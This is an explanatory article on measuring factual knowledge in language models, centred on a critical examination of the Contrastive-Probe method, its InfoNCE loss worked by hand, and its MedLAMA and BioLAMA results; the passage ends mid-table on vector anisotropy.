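# Eliciting Stored Knowledge from Language Models by Contrastive Tuning Without Labels, and Whether the Gains Reflect Real Knowledge

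## How facts are read out of a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text with a word missing and computes how likely each possible word is to fill the gap. After training on very large amounts of ordinary writing, a model can complete many sentences with correct facts about people, places, drugs or companies. Since 2019 researchers have tried to measure how many facts a model holds. They use probes, which are any procedures that read an answer or a property out of a trained model, including procedures that are themselves trained to do so.

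Language models often score poorly on specialist subjects. In *Rewire-then-Probe*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested a range of models on 19,000 medical queries. With existing probes, the models gave a correct answer among their first ten for at most 3 percent of the queries. The researchers then trained some of the models further, for under a minute, on 10,000 unlabelled sentences. They used contrastive tuning, which makes a model's internal representations of paired texts similar and those of other texts dissimilar. One model, BioBERT, improved from 3 to 15 percent. Meng and colleagues concluded that the extra correct answers came from what the model had already stored, not from the new sentences. Whether that follows depends first on what such a score measures.

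### Models and vectors

Pre-training, the long first stage of a model's training, requires no human-written answers. Software hides part of a text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a common word or a fragment of a rarer one) in its vocabulary. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model would give the hidden part a higher probability.

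A generative model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and writes text by appending each prediction and predicting again. A masked model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, which suits it to analysing text more than to writing it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known masked model, also called BERT. Its training hides 15 percent of the tokens (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023).

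Inside either kind of model, text takes the form of vectors, which are lists of numbers. An encoder is a model, or part of one, that turns a piece of text into a vector. The usual measure of how close two vectors u and v lie is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

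The experiments with contrastive tuning on encoders date from 2021 and 2022, and most used BERT or related models. Today's leading models are generative. If a new procedure gets more right answers out of either kind of model, the question is whether the model already held those facts.

### The LAMA benchmark and its lower bound

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues set the pattern for most later tests in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation they wrote one template by hand, then filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ____". By their definition, a model knows the fact if it predicts "Florence" for the blank.

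The largest part of their benchmark, LAMA, consists of about 34,000 facts across 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database. The object of each fact, which the model has to predict, is a single token, and every model ranks the same list of about 21,000 tokens. With no further training, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of these facts, averaged over relations, and the smaller version did so for 31.1 percent. The larger BERT reached 74.5 percent on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but 24.3 percent on relations where both sides can have many partners.

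Petroni and colleagues treated such scores as a lower bound on what a model holds, because a hand-written template can miss a stored fact if its wording doesn't match. They compared this to a conventional database that files a fact under "works for" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is working for".

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model can miss a fact under one wording and give it under another. BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second for "DirectX is developed by ____", but ranked Microsoft first for "____ released the DirectX". The probability of a word depends on everything around the blank, and the model may have been trained on sentences that state the fact quite differently from the query. Changing only "plays in" to "plays at" in the template about a player's position on the field raised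 accuracy on that relation by 23 points. Jiang and colleagues mined Wikipedia for better wordings and combined several per relation, which raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1 to 39.6 percent. They called this a tighter lower bound on what the model knows.

The argument holds for wrong answers, because a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. But a score is a lower bound on stored facts only if the correct answers come from stored facts, and some may not. A rule that always names the most common object of each relation scores 22 percent on LAMA, and Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned associations between names that occur together. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that optimised prompts can learn regularities from the facts that researchers use to tune them, which adds further doubt.

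Newer models are less sensitive to how a question is worded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared close-to-source and natural phrasings of the same questions across 13 generative models and found no significant effect. The direction of the question still matters. Of the facts it could reproduce in context, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74 percent when the question reversed that order, going from object to subject.

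### Three readouts

The last step of a probe is the readout, which turns the model's internal state into an answer. Meng and colleagues sort the existing methods into three kinds, each of which can be applied to the triple about Dante.

LAMA tests whether a model can fill in a blank. The model processes "Dante was born in ____" and produces a vector at the blank. A final layer converts that vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The answer is correct if "Florence" gets the highest probability. Because this method ranks the whole vocabulary, it also shows near misses. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was also born in Florence, the larger BERT assigned Rome and Florence about 17 percent each, with Rome slightly ahead. Near misses are usually measured with acc@k, the share of queries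 for which a correct answer is among the top k returned. Conti's birthplace counts as correct at acc@5 but not at acc@1. Across LAMA's Wikidata facts, BERT ranked the right object in its top ten about 60 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as it ranked it first.

The method is awkward for names longer than one token. In Meng and colleagues' medical test, only 2.6 percent of the answers are single tokens, so the probe must usually fill several blanks with tokens that fit together.

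Generating text avoids the fixed number of blanks. The model receives "Where was Dante born?" and writes an answer of any length, token by token. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested the generative model T5 this way in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, after training it on question-and-answer pairs, and compared the task to a closed-book exam. The difficulty is then in marking the answers. Their software removed capitals, articles and punctuation, then accepted only exact matches, so a model that writes "Firenze" is marked wrong unless the answer key lists that spelling.

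One way to read out a fact is to rank a set of candidate answers, such as every city that occurs as a birthplace in the test. One version puts each city into the sentence and compares the probabilities the model assigns. The other, which contrastive tuning relies on, encodes the query and each candidate as vectors and picks the city with the highest cosine similarity to the query. For "Dante was born in ____", it picks Florence if that vector is closer to the query's than the vectors of the other cities are. Names with several tokens are not a problem in this version because each candidate is encoded as a single vector.

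A list of candidate answers makes the task easier, though. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) divides the task into finding the right type of answer and finding the right answer within that type. A model that fills a blank has to do both, because "Dante was born in poverty" is also a good sentence. A model given a list of cities only has to do the second. With such lists, the smaller BERT scored 39.6 percent on LAMA, while fastText, a much simpler system that assigns fixed vectors to words and word pieces, scored 41.2 percent. fastText was given only the subject of each query, not the relation.

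### What moves a score

Every score therefore depends on the model, any tuning, the readout (including its candidate set, if it has one) and the answer key. Changing any one of these alone can change the score.

The tests are meant to measure how results differ between models. Using the same Wikidata facts and vocabulary, Petroni and colleagues measured an accuracy of 18.3 percent for Transformer-XL, which reads from left to right, and 32.3 percent for the larger BERT model.

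Tuning can have an effect of similar size. Roberts and colleagues trained the largest T5 for another 100,000 steps on sentences with names and dates blanked out, before the usual training on questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, rose from 42.3 to 51.0 percent. The sentences came from Wikipedia, so the extra training may have taught the model new facts as well as made stored ones easier to retrieve, and the two effects can't be separated from the score alone. BioBERT's rise from 3 to 15 percent may not come from tuning alone either, because the untuned model ranked candidates by token probabilities and the tuned one by cosine similarity.

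Restricting the smaller BERT's answers to a candidate set raised its score from 31.1 to 39.6 percent. Jiang and colleagues reached the same figure by improving the wording of the prompts. Neither change altered the model's weights. The choice of candidates also matters. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) offered a model the right answer and four wrong ones. It scored 67.4 percent when they drew the wrong answers at random from the same relation, and 51.6 percent when they chose close rivals, such as a country's largest non-capital city.

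In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. They paired each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, and scored each method by the share of these eight pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher. Ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them ordered three pairs correctly, and adjusting that probability for length ordered two correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of "True", ordered five correctly. A simple classifier that they had trained on the model's internal vectors for other questions ordered all eight correctly.

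Finally, the answer key can be wrong or incomplete. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers that software had marked wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries. Forty were correct but phrased differently or missing from the key, and another 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source article. Adjusting for both raised the score from 36.2 to 57.8. Meng and colleagues had a biologist re-mark 150 medical answers, the top ten for each of 15 queries. Only 13 were correct according to the database, but the biologist judged 33 correct. Meng and colleagues report this as a rise in acc@10 from 8.67 to 22 percent, but these are percentages of individual answers, and acc@10 normally counts queries.

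### What "the model knows it" can mean

Saying that a model knows a fact can mean that training left a trace of the fact in the weights, that a specified procedure can extract the fact, or that the model uses the fact when it answers. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The direct way to test for a trace is to change the training data. Oji and colleagues further trained an English model on Persian text, then tested it in Persian on five-option questions that included wrong options close to the right answer. It answered 46.6 percent correctly. When they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of the facts before training, the score fell to 32.4 percent. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text left it at 47.2 percent, so the drop came from the missing sentences and not from the smaller corpus. Few studies can do this, because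 it requires retraining the model.

Nearly all the scores above measure extraction, as does the gain from contrastive tuning, but Meng and colleagues used that gain to draw a conclusion about the trace. Whether a fact can be extracted always depends on the procedure. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, and as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two of them reversed. By these standards, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without intermediate reasoning. Both figures describe behaviour. The first comes closer to showing a trace, especially as the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be inferred from the passage, but it still depends on a particular probe. Gekhman and colleagues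 found a wider gap between procedures. For 9 percent of their questions, the classifier on internal vectors ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Information can sit in a model's internal state without affecting what the model writes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that classifiers of this sort measure whether information is available, not whether it has any causal role. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the process as two lenses in series, either of which can introduce distortion. The first encodes the text in an internal representation, and the second reads that representation out as an answer.

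To test whether a model uses the information in its internal state, researchers alter that state and watch the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the broader category that a concept belongs to could often be read from the internal vectors of the model Qwen3 14B, but altering the directions that encoded it had only a weak effect on the model's output. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A classifier used internal vectors to predict, with 66 percent accuracy, whether a model's answer would be correct, yet deleting the signal it relied on changed only 1.5 percent of the model's answers. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the signal was weak, and the deletion may have missed the parts of the model where the signal affects its answers.

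## Contrastive-Probe: the method, the results and the argument for stored knowledge

The Contrastive-Probe procedure raised BioBERT's score from 3 to 15 percent. Meng and colleagues posted it in October 2021 and published it at the ACL conference in May 2022. They wanted a probe that learns nothing about the facts in the test. Zhong, Friedman and Chen had found that prompts tuned on known facts can pick up regularities from those facts, so such prompts cannot guarantee this. Contrastive-Probe avoids the problem by tuning on raw sentences.

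### From sentences to pairs

The procedure starts with 10,000 random sentences from the kind of text the model saw in pre-training. Meng and colleagues took them from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for the biomedical models and from Wikipedia for BERT. Software replaces the last half of each sentence, apart from the full stop, with a single blank. "Social-distancing largely reduces coronavirus infections" becomes the query "Social-distancing largely ____", with the answer "reduces coronavirus infections". Nobody labels the sentences or checks whether they are true.

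The encoder is the language model without the final layer that produces token probabilities. It represents each query and each answer as one vector, taken from a special token at the start of the text. Before tuning, the model has not been trained to place a query's vector near the vector of its answer. Tuning trains the encoder to do this by matching each beginning to the right ending in a batch of mixed-up beginnings and endings.

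All 19 query templates in Meng and colleagues' test put the missing object at the end of the sentence. A test query such as "Entecavir may prevent ____" therefore has the same form as the tuning queries, and its answer, "Hepatitis B", corresponds to the half missing from a tuning query.

### The loss, worked by hand

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Contrastive-Probe uses a loss called InfoNCE:

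L = − Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xₚ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) / τ) ]

Here xᵢ is a query, xₚ is the answer from the same sentence, and f is the encoder, so f(xᵢ) is the query's vector. The first sum runs over the N queries in a batch. The second runs over the candidate matches xⱼ, which are the queries and answers in the batch. The function cos is cosine similarity. The temperature τ (tau) is a small fixed number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts, and Meng and colleagues set it to 0.03. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, so the fraction is the right answer's share of the total. Its negative logarithm is 0 when the share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks.

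Suppose a batch has three sentences. The first is the one about social distancing. The other two are "Insulin lowers the level of glucose in the blood" and "Most antibiotics have no effect on viruses". Q1, Q2 and Q3 are their beginnings, and A1, A2 and A3 are their endings. The similarities below are invented.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | – | 0.69 | 0.63 |
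| Q2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.69 | – | 0.60 |
| Q3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | – |

For Q1, dividing the similarities by 0.03 gives 24 for the right answer and 23, 22, 23 and 21 for the other texts. Only the differences matter, so we can subtract 24 from each before taking exponentials. This gives 1 for the right answer and 0.368, 0.135, 0.368 and 0.050 for the rest, which add up to 1.921. The right answer's share is 1/1.921, or 0.52, and the loss is −log 0.52, or 0.65.

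Q2 is closer to A1 and to Q1 than to its own answer. Its terms are 1 for A2, 2.718 for A1, 0.368 for A3, 2.718 for Q1 and 0.135 for Q3, which add up to 6.940. The right answer's share is 0.14 and the loss is 1.94, which is higher than the 1.61 it would be if all five similarities were equal. For Q3 the terms add up to 1.125, the share is 0.89 and the loss is 0.12. The loss for the whole batch is 0.65 + 1.94 + 0.12 = 2.71.

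Training changes the weights to lower this total. The slope of a query's loss with respect to the similarity of its right answer is −(1 − share)/τ. This is about −28.5 for Q2 and −3.7 for Q3, so the loss is most sensitive to the pair that the encoder gets most wrong. If later steps raise the similarity between Q2 and A2 to 0.75 and lower Q2's similarity to both A1 and Q1 to 0.60, the loss for Q2 falls to 0.04. The loss for Q1 also falls, to 0.45, because Q2 is now less similar to Q1. The batch total is then 0.61.

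A small temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. With τ = 1, the right answer's share for Q2 would be 0.20, almost exactly what it would be if all five texts were equally similar, so training would push the encoder only weakly to separate them.

The worked example includes the right answer in the second sum. *Fast, Effective, and Self-Supervised* (Liu, Vulić and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method that Contrastive-Probe adapts, leaves it out. Leaving it out would make the loss for Q3 −2.08, but training would still pull matching texts together and push others apart.

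The loss does not measure whether a text is true. The encoder can lower it by using a fact, such as what insulin does, but also by matching texts on topic, style, or a word that both halves of a sentence happen to share.

Meng and colleagues stop tuning after 200 steps and freeze the weights. The tuned encoder then ranks the candidate answers by cosine similarity to the query. The candidate set contains the benchmark's entities of every type, so a question about a drug's use can return a gene.

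### The scores on MedLAMA

Meng and colleagues built their test, MedLAMA, from the UMLS Metathesaurus, which combines more than 150 medical vocabularies and contains 3.6 million entities and over 35 million triples. They kept 19 of its 818 relation types, including "might treat" and "is encoded by gene". They dropped uninformative relations and names unlike ordinary language, such as "t(8;21)(q22;q22)", which denotes a chromosome abnormality. Each relation has 1,000 randomly chosen queries. A query has 2.3 right answers on average and at most ten, and the probe needs to find only one of them.

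Existing methods did badly. Generative models reached at most 0.70 percent acc@1 and 2.03 percent acc@10. X-FACTR, a method for filling several blanks together, reached at most 0.74 percent acc@1. The best acc@10 among these methods was BioBERT's 3.03 percent, which came from ranking candidate names by the average log probability of their tokens.

The next table shows the scores after contrastive tuning. Each score is an average over ten runs, each using a different set of sentences, and the ± values are standard deviations. The hard set leaves out queries that share too many words with their answers.

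| Model | Full set, acc@1 | Full set, acc@10 | Hard set, acc@1 | Hard set, acc@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.95 | 6.96 ± 0.96 | 0.67 | 3.27 ± 0.54 |
| ClinicalBERT | 1.83 | 8.64 ± 0.79 | 0.71 | 5.45 ± 1.06 |
| BioBERT | 3.28 | 15.46 ± 0.93 | 2.14 | 12.59 ± 1.19 |
| SciBERT | 3.64 | 18.11 ± 1.95 | 2.14 | 14.64 ± 2.01 |
| BlueBERT | 4.87 | 19.87 ± 0.62 | 4.12 | 18.18 ± 0.77 |
| PubMedBERT | 5.71 | 24.31 ± 1.29 | 4.49 | 21.74 ± 1.21 |
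| UmlsBERT | 2.94 | 11.64 ± 0.46 | 1.80 | 7.75 ± 0.42 |
| CoderBERT | 8.00 | 26.41 ± 1.08 | 6.08 | 22.69 ± 1.10 |
| SapBERT | 7.80 | 30.41 ± 1.23 | 5.15 | 26.09 ± 1.17 |

BioBERT's acc@10 rises fivefold, from about 580 of the 19,000 queries to about 2,900. BlueBERT's rises from 1.39 to 19.87 percent and BERT's from 0.73 to 6.96 percent. The best result with the older methods was BioBERT's 3 percent, and the best for a plain model with Contrastive-Probe was PubMedBERT's 24 percent, so the rise from 3 to 24 percent compares two different models. Meng and colleagues had no earlier score for PubMedBERT because the older methods need the model's final layer, which was not publicly available.

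The differences between models are the best evidence in the table that pre-training matters. BERT and PubMedBERT went through the same tuning procedure and readout, but PubMedBERT scored 21.74 percent on the hard set and BERT scored 3.27 percent. Their tuning sentences came from different sources, but Meng and colleagues report similar results when they use Wikipedia instead of PubMed. Something in PubMedBERT's original weights must therefore account for most of its score. It may be facts, or a better encoding of how medical names and topics go together.

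According to Liu and colleagues, SapBERT is PubMedBERT trained further on more than ten million synonyms from UMLS, to bring different names for the same thing closer together. This training teaches the model that two names refer to the same disease, but not which drug treats it. SapBERT still scored 30.41 percent on MedLAMA, compared with 24.31 percent for PubMedBERT. Meng and colleagues present this as a benefit of adding knowledge to a model, and synonyms are a kind of knowledge. But a model can therefore score higher by representing names better, without learning any more of the relations being tested.

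### Relations and layers

The models rank differently depending on the relation. BlueBERT did best at identifying the normal tissue a disease stems from, and PubMedBERT at identifying the gene that encodes a gene product. Meng and colleagues suspect that the models' training texts explain the difference, but they did not test this.

Meng and colleagues also looked for where in the network the answers come from. BERT-like models process text in layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below. They cut PubMedBERT and other models down to the first 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 of their 12 layers and applied Contrastive-Probe to what remained. Removing only the last layer did little harm, but removing the last three lowered the score substantially.

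The relation "is associated morphology of" was an exception to this pattern. PubMedBERT did best on it with only its first three layers, at over 15 percent accuracy. Meng and colleagues conclude that different layers hold different types of knowledge, but their own example of an easy query suggests a simpler explanation. The query uses this relation, with "Posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula" as the subject and "Traumatic arteriovenous fistula" as the right answer. If many of the relation's queries look like this, three layers may be enough because the encoder only has to match similar names, and further processing may even reduce accuracy.

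A truncated model is also tuned for 200 steps before testing, so the result indicates what a short network can do after tuning. That is not quite the same as what its first layers stored beforehand.

### The expert check

Meng and colleagues argue that even the scores after tuning are too low, because UMLS does not list every true answer. Their evidence is the check in which a biologist accepted 33 of PubMedBERT's 150 answers, while UMLS listed only 13. On a scale from 1 to 5, the biologist gave top marks to 20 answers that UMLS does not list. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, because the biologist also gave three of the answers in UMLS only a 3. Either 30 answers received top marks rather than 33, or UMLS listed 16 answers rather than 13.

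The content of the extra answers matters more than this difference of three. One of the four queries that Meng and colleagues print in full is "Refractory Monomorphic Post-Transplant Lymphoproliferative Disorder may have ____". UMLS lists swollen lymph nodes, an aggressive course and disease outside the lymph nodes as answers. The biologist accepted six others. Five were related disorders with almost the same name, such as "Early post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder", and the sixth was the disorder in the query itself.

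The wording of the query may be to blame, because the template shortens the UMLS relation "disease may have finding" to "may have", and it is not exactly false that a disorder may have, or be, a form of itself. For another query, the biologist accepted "Tuberin" as the gene that encodes the protein tuberin, although the gene's name in UMLS is TSC2.

At least seven of the 20 extra answers are thus the subject of the query or a close variant of it. Others are sound. For example, UMLS lists "Hypertension" among the conditions that the drug moexipril might treat, and the biologist also accepted "Essential Hypertension", the usual form of high blood pressure. The check supports the claim that the answer key is incomplete. It is weaker evidence that the model holds more medical facts than its score against the key suggests, because an encoder that ranks by similarity tends to return names that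 resemble the query, whether or not it holds the fact.

### A second benchmark

While Meng and colleagues were writing, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) released another medical test, BioLAMA, in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* Its 49,000 triples come from UMLS, Wikidata and the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which covers the effects of chemicals on genes and diseases. The researchers removed every triple whose answer appears inside its subject, such as "iron" in "iron deficiency". They had models fill in blanks in hand-written templates without a list of candidates, so a model could write any string of tokens.

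Meng and colleagues ran Contrastive-Probe on the same benchmark. The table gives acc@1 and acc@5 in percent. Its last row shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for each relation.

| Model and method | CTD | UMLS | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, filling blanks | 0.42 / 3.25 | 1.16 / 3.82 | 3.67 / 11.20 |
| BioBERT, Contrastive-Probe | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 3.89 | 1.04 / 4.51 |
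| Bio-LM, filling blanks | 1.77 / 7.30 | 3.44 / 8.88 | 11.97 / 25.92 |
| Bio-LM, Contrastive-Probe | 1.70 / 4.26 | 1.27 / 5.01 | 4.32 / 18.74 |
| PubMedBERT, Contrastive-Probe | 2.60 / 8.87 | 4.93 / 18.33 | 10.20 / 35.14 |
| Most common answer | 11.13 / – | 9.67 / – | 5.76 / – |

For BioBERT, Contrastive-Probe does worse than plain blank-filling in five of the six comparisons and leads by 0.07 points in the other. For Bio-LM, another model trained on PubMed, it does worse in all six. (Meng and colleagues reprint one of Bio-LM's blank-filling scores as 1.17 instead of 1.77, which would put Contrastive-Probe ahead there.) Meng and colleagues call the results promising and point out that PubMedBERT does well without any training on facts. Its acc@5 of 35.14 percent is the highest on the Wikidata triples, but PubMedBERT is again the model with no blank-filling score to compare.

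This counts against the view that tuning simply makes more of a model's knowledge accessible. Blank-filling had a harder task on BioLAMA because it had to build each name token by token, without a list of candidates, yet for two models it found more correct answers than Contrastive-Probe. Bio-LM's top answer was correct for 12 percent of the Wikidata triples before tuning and 4 percent afterwards, so the tuned encoder fails to return many facts that the original model could produce.

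Removing answers that appear in the subject can't be the whole explanation, since BioBERT still reached 12.59 percent on MedLAMA's hard set. The two groups may also have tested different versions of BioBERT. Existing releases lacked the layer that fills blanks, so Sung and colleagues trained a new version that had one. Another possibility is that settings that suit MedLAMA work poorly on BioLAMA, since Meng and colleagues say the best number of tuning steps differs between datasets.

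All these scores need caution because, as the last row of the table shows, always naming the most common answer beats every model in the table at acc@1 on the CTD and UMLS triples. Sung and colleagues found that even their best method, which trains the prompt on known facts, mostly returned the same few answers. When prompted for the symptoms of four different diseases, Bio-LM ranked headache or pain first each time. Meng and colleagues' comparison of methods on MedLAMA does not include the score for always naming the most common answer.

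### Choosing when to stop

Contrastive tuning can go on for too long. Meng and colleagues trained for 500 steps, saving the weights along the way, and found that accuracy peaked at a different point for each relation. They used the weights from step 200 for every model. They write that a fair choice would need a separate validation set, with queries used only for choosing settings, and that they don't know what it should contain.

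Step 200 was one of six stopping points that Meng and colleagues list, along with three learning rates, five proportions of the sentence to hide, four temperatures and four numbers of sentences. That makes 1,440 possible combinations, but they don't say how many they tried or which data they used to choose between them. They give results for only one of these settings, the proportion hidden, comparing all five values on the full and hard sets of MedLAMA.

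If they picked the settings by their scores on MedLAMA, its answers influenced the probe after all. Half a dozen settings can't encode thousands of medical facts, so this would not explain a rise from 3 to 15 percent. It could still inflate the result by a few points, and it would help explain why the method does so much worse on BioLAMA.

The differences between versions of Meng and colleagues' paper give an idea of how much the settings matter. The abstract in the published record still gives the best acc@10 as 28 percent, a figure from an earlier set of results without standard deviations. In that set, PubMedBERT scored 27.70 percent, BioBERT 19.59, SapBERT 24.53 and UmlsBERT 7.19. In the later averages over ten runs, BioBERT scored four points lower, SapBERT six points higher and UmlsBERT more than four points higher.

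These differences are at least four times the standard deviation over sets of sentences, so they are unlikely to come from luck in the choice of sentences. The settings probably changed too, since one version of the list gives step 150 as the stopping point and another gives step 200. In the earlier results PubMedBERT beats SapBERT at acc@10, and in the later ones SapBERT beats PubMedBERT. A claim about which model holds more medical knowledge would therefore have changed between drafts even though the models were the same.

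Meng and colleagues acknowledge that results also vary with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The standard deviations are one or two points, which is small compared with the overall gain but large enough to make the ranking of models with similar scores, such as SciBERT and BlueBERT, uncertain.

### Tuning or readout

BioBERT's rise from 3.03 to 15.46 percent combines the effects of the tuning and of the switch from token probabilities to cosine similarity. Both readouts rank candidate entities, so having a list of candidates does not account for the gain over this particular baseline. Separating the two changes would take four scores, and Meng and colleagues report two:

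| BioBERT, acc@10 | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3.03 | not reported |
| Tuned weights | not reported | 15.46 |

The score in the upper right would show how much of the gain came from the new readout and how much from the tuning. If the untuned encoder reached 10 percent by cosine similarity, about seven of the twelve points would come from the readout and five from the tuning. If it reached 1 percent, tuning would account for the whole gain and more. Untuned encoders do quite well on a related task, in which Liu and colleagues had models match disease names in scientific text to entries in a medical vocabulary, again by similarity. PubMedBERT matched 77.8 percent before tuning and 90.9 percent after. But that task only requires recognising a name, and an encoder could be good at it while failing to connect a drug with the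 disease it treats.

Other findings by Meng and colleagues suggest that the older readouts were a large part of the problem. Contrastive-Probe does no better than blank-filling on single-token answers, but as answers get longer, its accuracy rises while blank-filling's falls sharply. One would expect this if the models had the facts but could not spell out long names, though longer names also give an encoder more words to match.

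The printed examples support this. For the query about moexipril, blank-filling with untuned BlueBERT gave "hypertension" as its first answer. For the query about the lymphoproliferative disorder, it gave "manifestations", "relapses" and "phenotype", and the generative model SciFive gave "similar to this" and "similar to our case". The answers to the second query are plausible ways to continue a sentence in a medical paper. They are wrong only because the test requires the name of an entity, and a readout that ranks entities cannot return them.

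Meng and colleagues also report no control that uses an encoder with random weights. Such a network would have the same design, get the same 200 steps of tuning and rank candidates in the same way. It would have no pre-training, so its score would come only from the tuning sentences, shared words or chance. BERT is the nearest substitute, and its 3.27 percent on the hard set suggests that the score would be low. But BERT's pre-training included Wikipedia, which has many articles on medicine, so some of that 3.27 percent may be real knowledge.

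### Later work

Later researchers disagree more about what kind of probe the method is than about its results. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, divides probes into those that use a model's original weights and those that adapt them first. It places Meng and colleagues' method in the second group, alongside that of Roberts and colleagues, who trained T5 on questions and answers. It also notes the argument for leaving the weights unchanged, which is that this preserves the facts from pre-training.

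*Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing* (Yao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) credits Contrastive-Probe with handling answers of several tokens, but tests 12 models on BioLAMA without changing their weights. The researchers put passages from medical records or papers in front of the query, one segment at a time, and measured how the rank of a correct target answer changed. When a new segment mentioned another correct answer, Bio-LM moved the target up by 1.59 places on average. When the segment mentioned a wrong answer, the target fell by 0.88 places.

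A model that merely copied names from the passage should treat correct and wrong names alike. The passages might still contain hints, because symptoms of the same disease tend to occur in similar sentences. But unlike Contrastive-Probe, this design compares right and wrong answers under otherwise similar conditions.

### The argument for stored knowledge

Meng and colleagues credit the additional correct answers to "the original pretrained parameters", and conclude that the true lower bound on what the models know is higher than earlier probes suggested. Their explicit support is that ten different samples of sentences gave similar results, and that Wikipedia worked about as well as PubMed. To get from there to stored knowledge, the argument needs three premises:

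1. The tuning supplied no relevant facts.
2. The probe could not have found the correct answers without the facts.
3. What the tuned encoder returns may be credited to the original model.

Therefore, the gain in score measures knowledge that the original model had stored.

Meng and colleagues argue directly for the first premise. If it were false, the model might have learned what entecavir prevents from one of the 10,000 sentences, and the higher score would reflect new learning.

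The hard set, which filters out queries whose answers overlap with their wording, partly supports the claim that correct answers reflect stored facts. If an encoder matches "Magnesium Chloride may prevent ____" with "Magnesium Deficiency" because both contain "magnesium", the answer is correct but is no evidence of a stored fact, even if the tuning taught the model nothing.

They assume the third premise. The tuned encoder has different weights from the original model and gives its answers in a different way. Suppose pre-training left BioBERT with detailed vectors for a drug and a disease but no link between them, and tuning then moved the vectors closer together because the drug and the disease occur in similar contexts. The tuning sentences would contain no fact about the drug, and the drug's name would share no word with the disease's, but it would still be wrong to say that BioBERT already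 knew what the drug treats.

BioBERT's gain of 12.43 points on MedLAMA is a net figure. The results on BioLAMA suggest that tuning can lose some correct answers while it finds others, so the newly correct answers on MedLAMA could make up anywhere from 12.43 to 15.46 percent of the queries. Each premise may also hold for some of these answers and fail for others, in which case only part of the gain would count as stored knowledge.

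## Whether the tuning adds facts or rearranges the representations

The first premise, that the tuning supplied no relevant facts, is plausible. BioBERT answered about 2,360 more MedLAMA queries after tuning than before. If the 10,000 tuning sentences had supplied those answers, nearly one in four would have had to state a fact that the test covers. But Meng and colleagues used random samples of both sentences and queries from very large collections, so that much overlap would be a coincidence, and it would have had to happen in all ten sets of sentences.

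Tuning may instead achieve the gain by rearranging the vectors an encoder already produces, so that cosine similarity reflects differences it didn't before.

### The narrow cone

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in BERT, in the generative model GPT-2 and in ELMo, a predecessor of BERT. If the vectors were isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. It was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors are therefore anisotropic, meaning they lie in a narrow cone.

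High cosines do no harm by themselves, because a ranking depends only on their order. The trouble is that when all vectors point nearly the same way, a difference along the shared direction hardly changes the angle between them. Take four invented vectors of two numbers each, whose average is (10, 0):

| | Vector | Cosine with query | Vector minus average | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
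| "Entecavir may prevent ____" | (11, 1) | – | (1, 1) | – |
| Hepatitis B | (11, 2) | 0.9960 | (1, 2) | 0.949 |
| Osteoporosis | (9, 1) | 0.9998 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Migraine | (9, −4) | 0.8733 | (−1, −4) | −0.857 |

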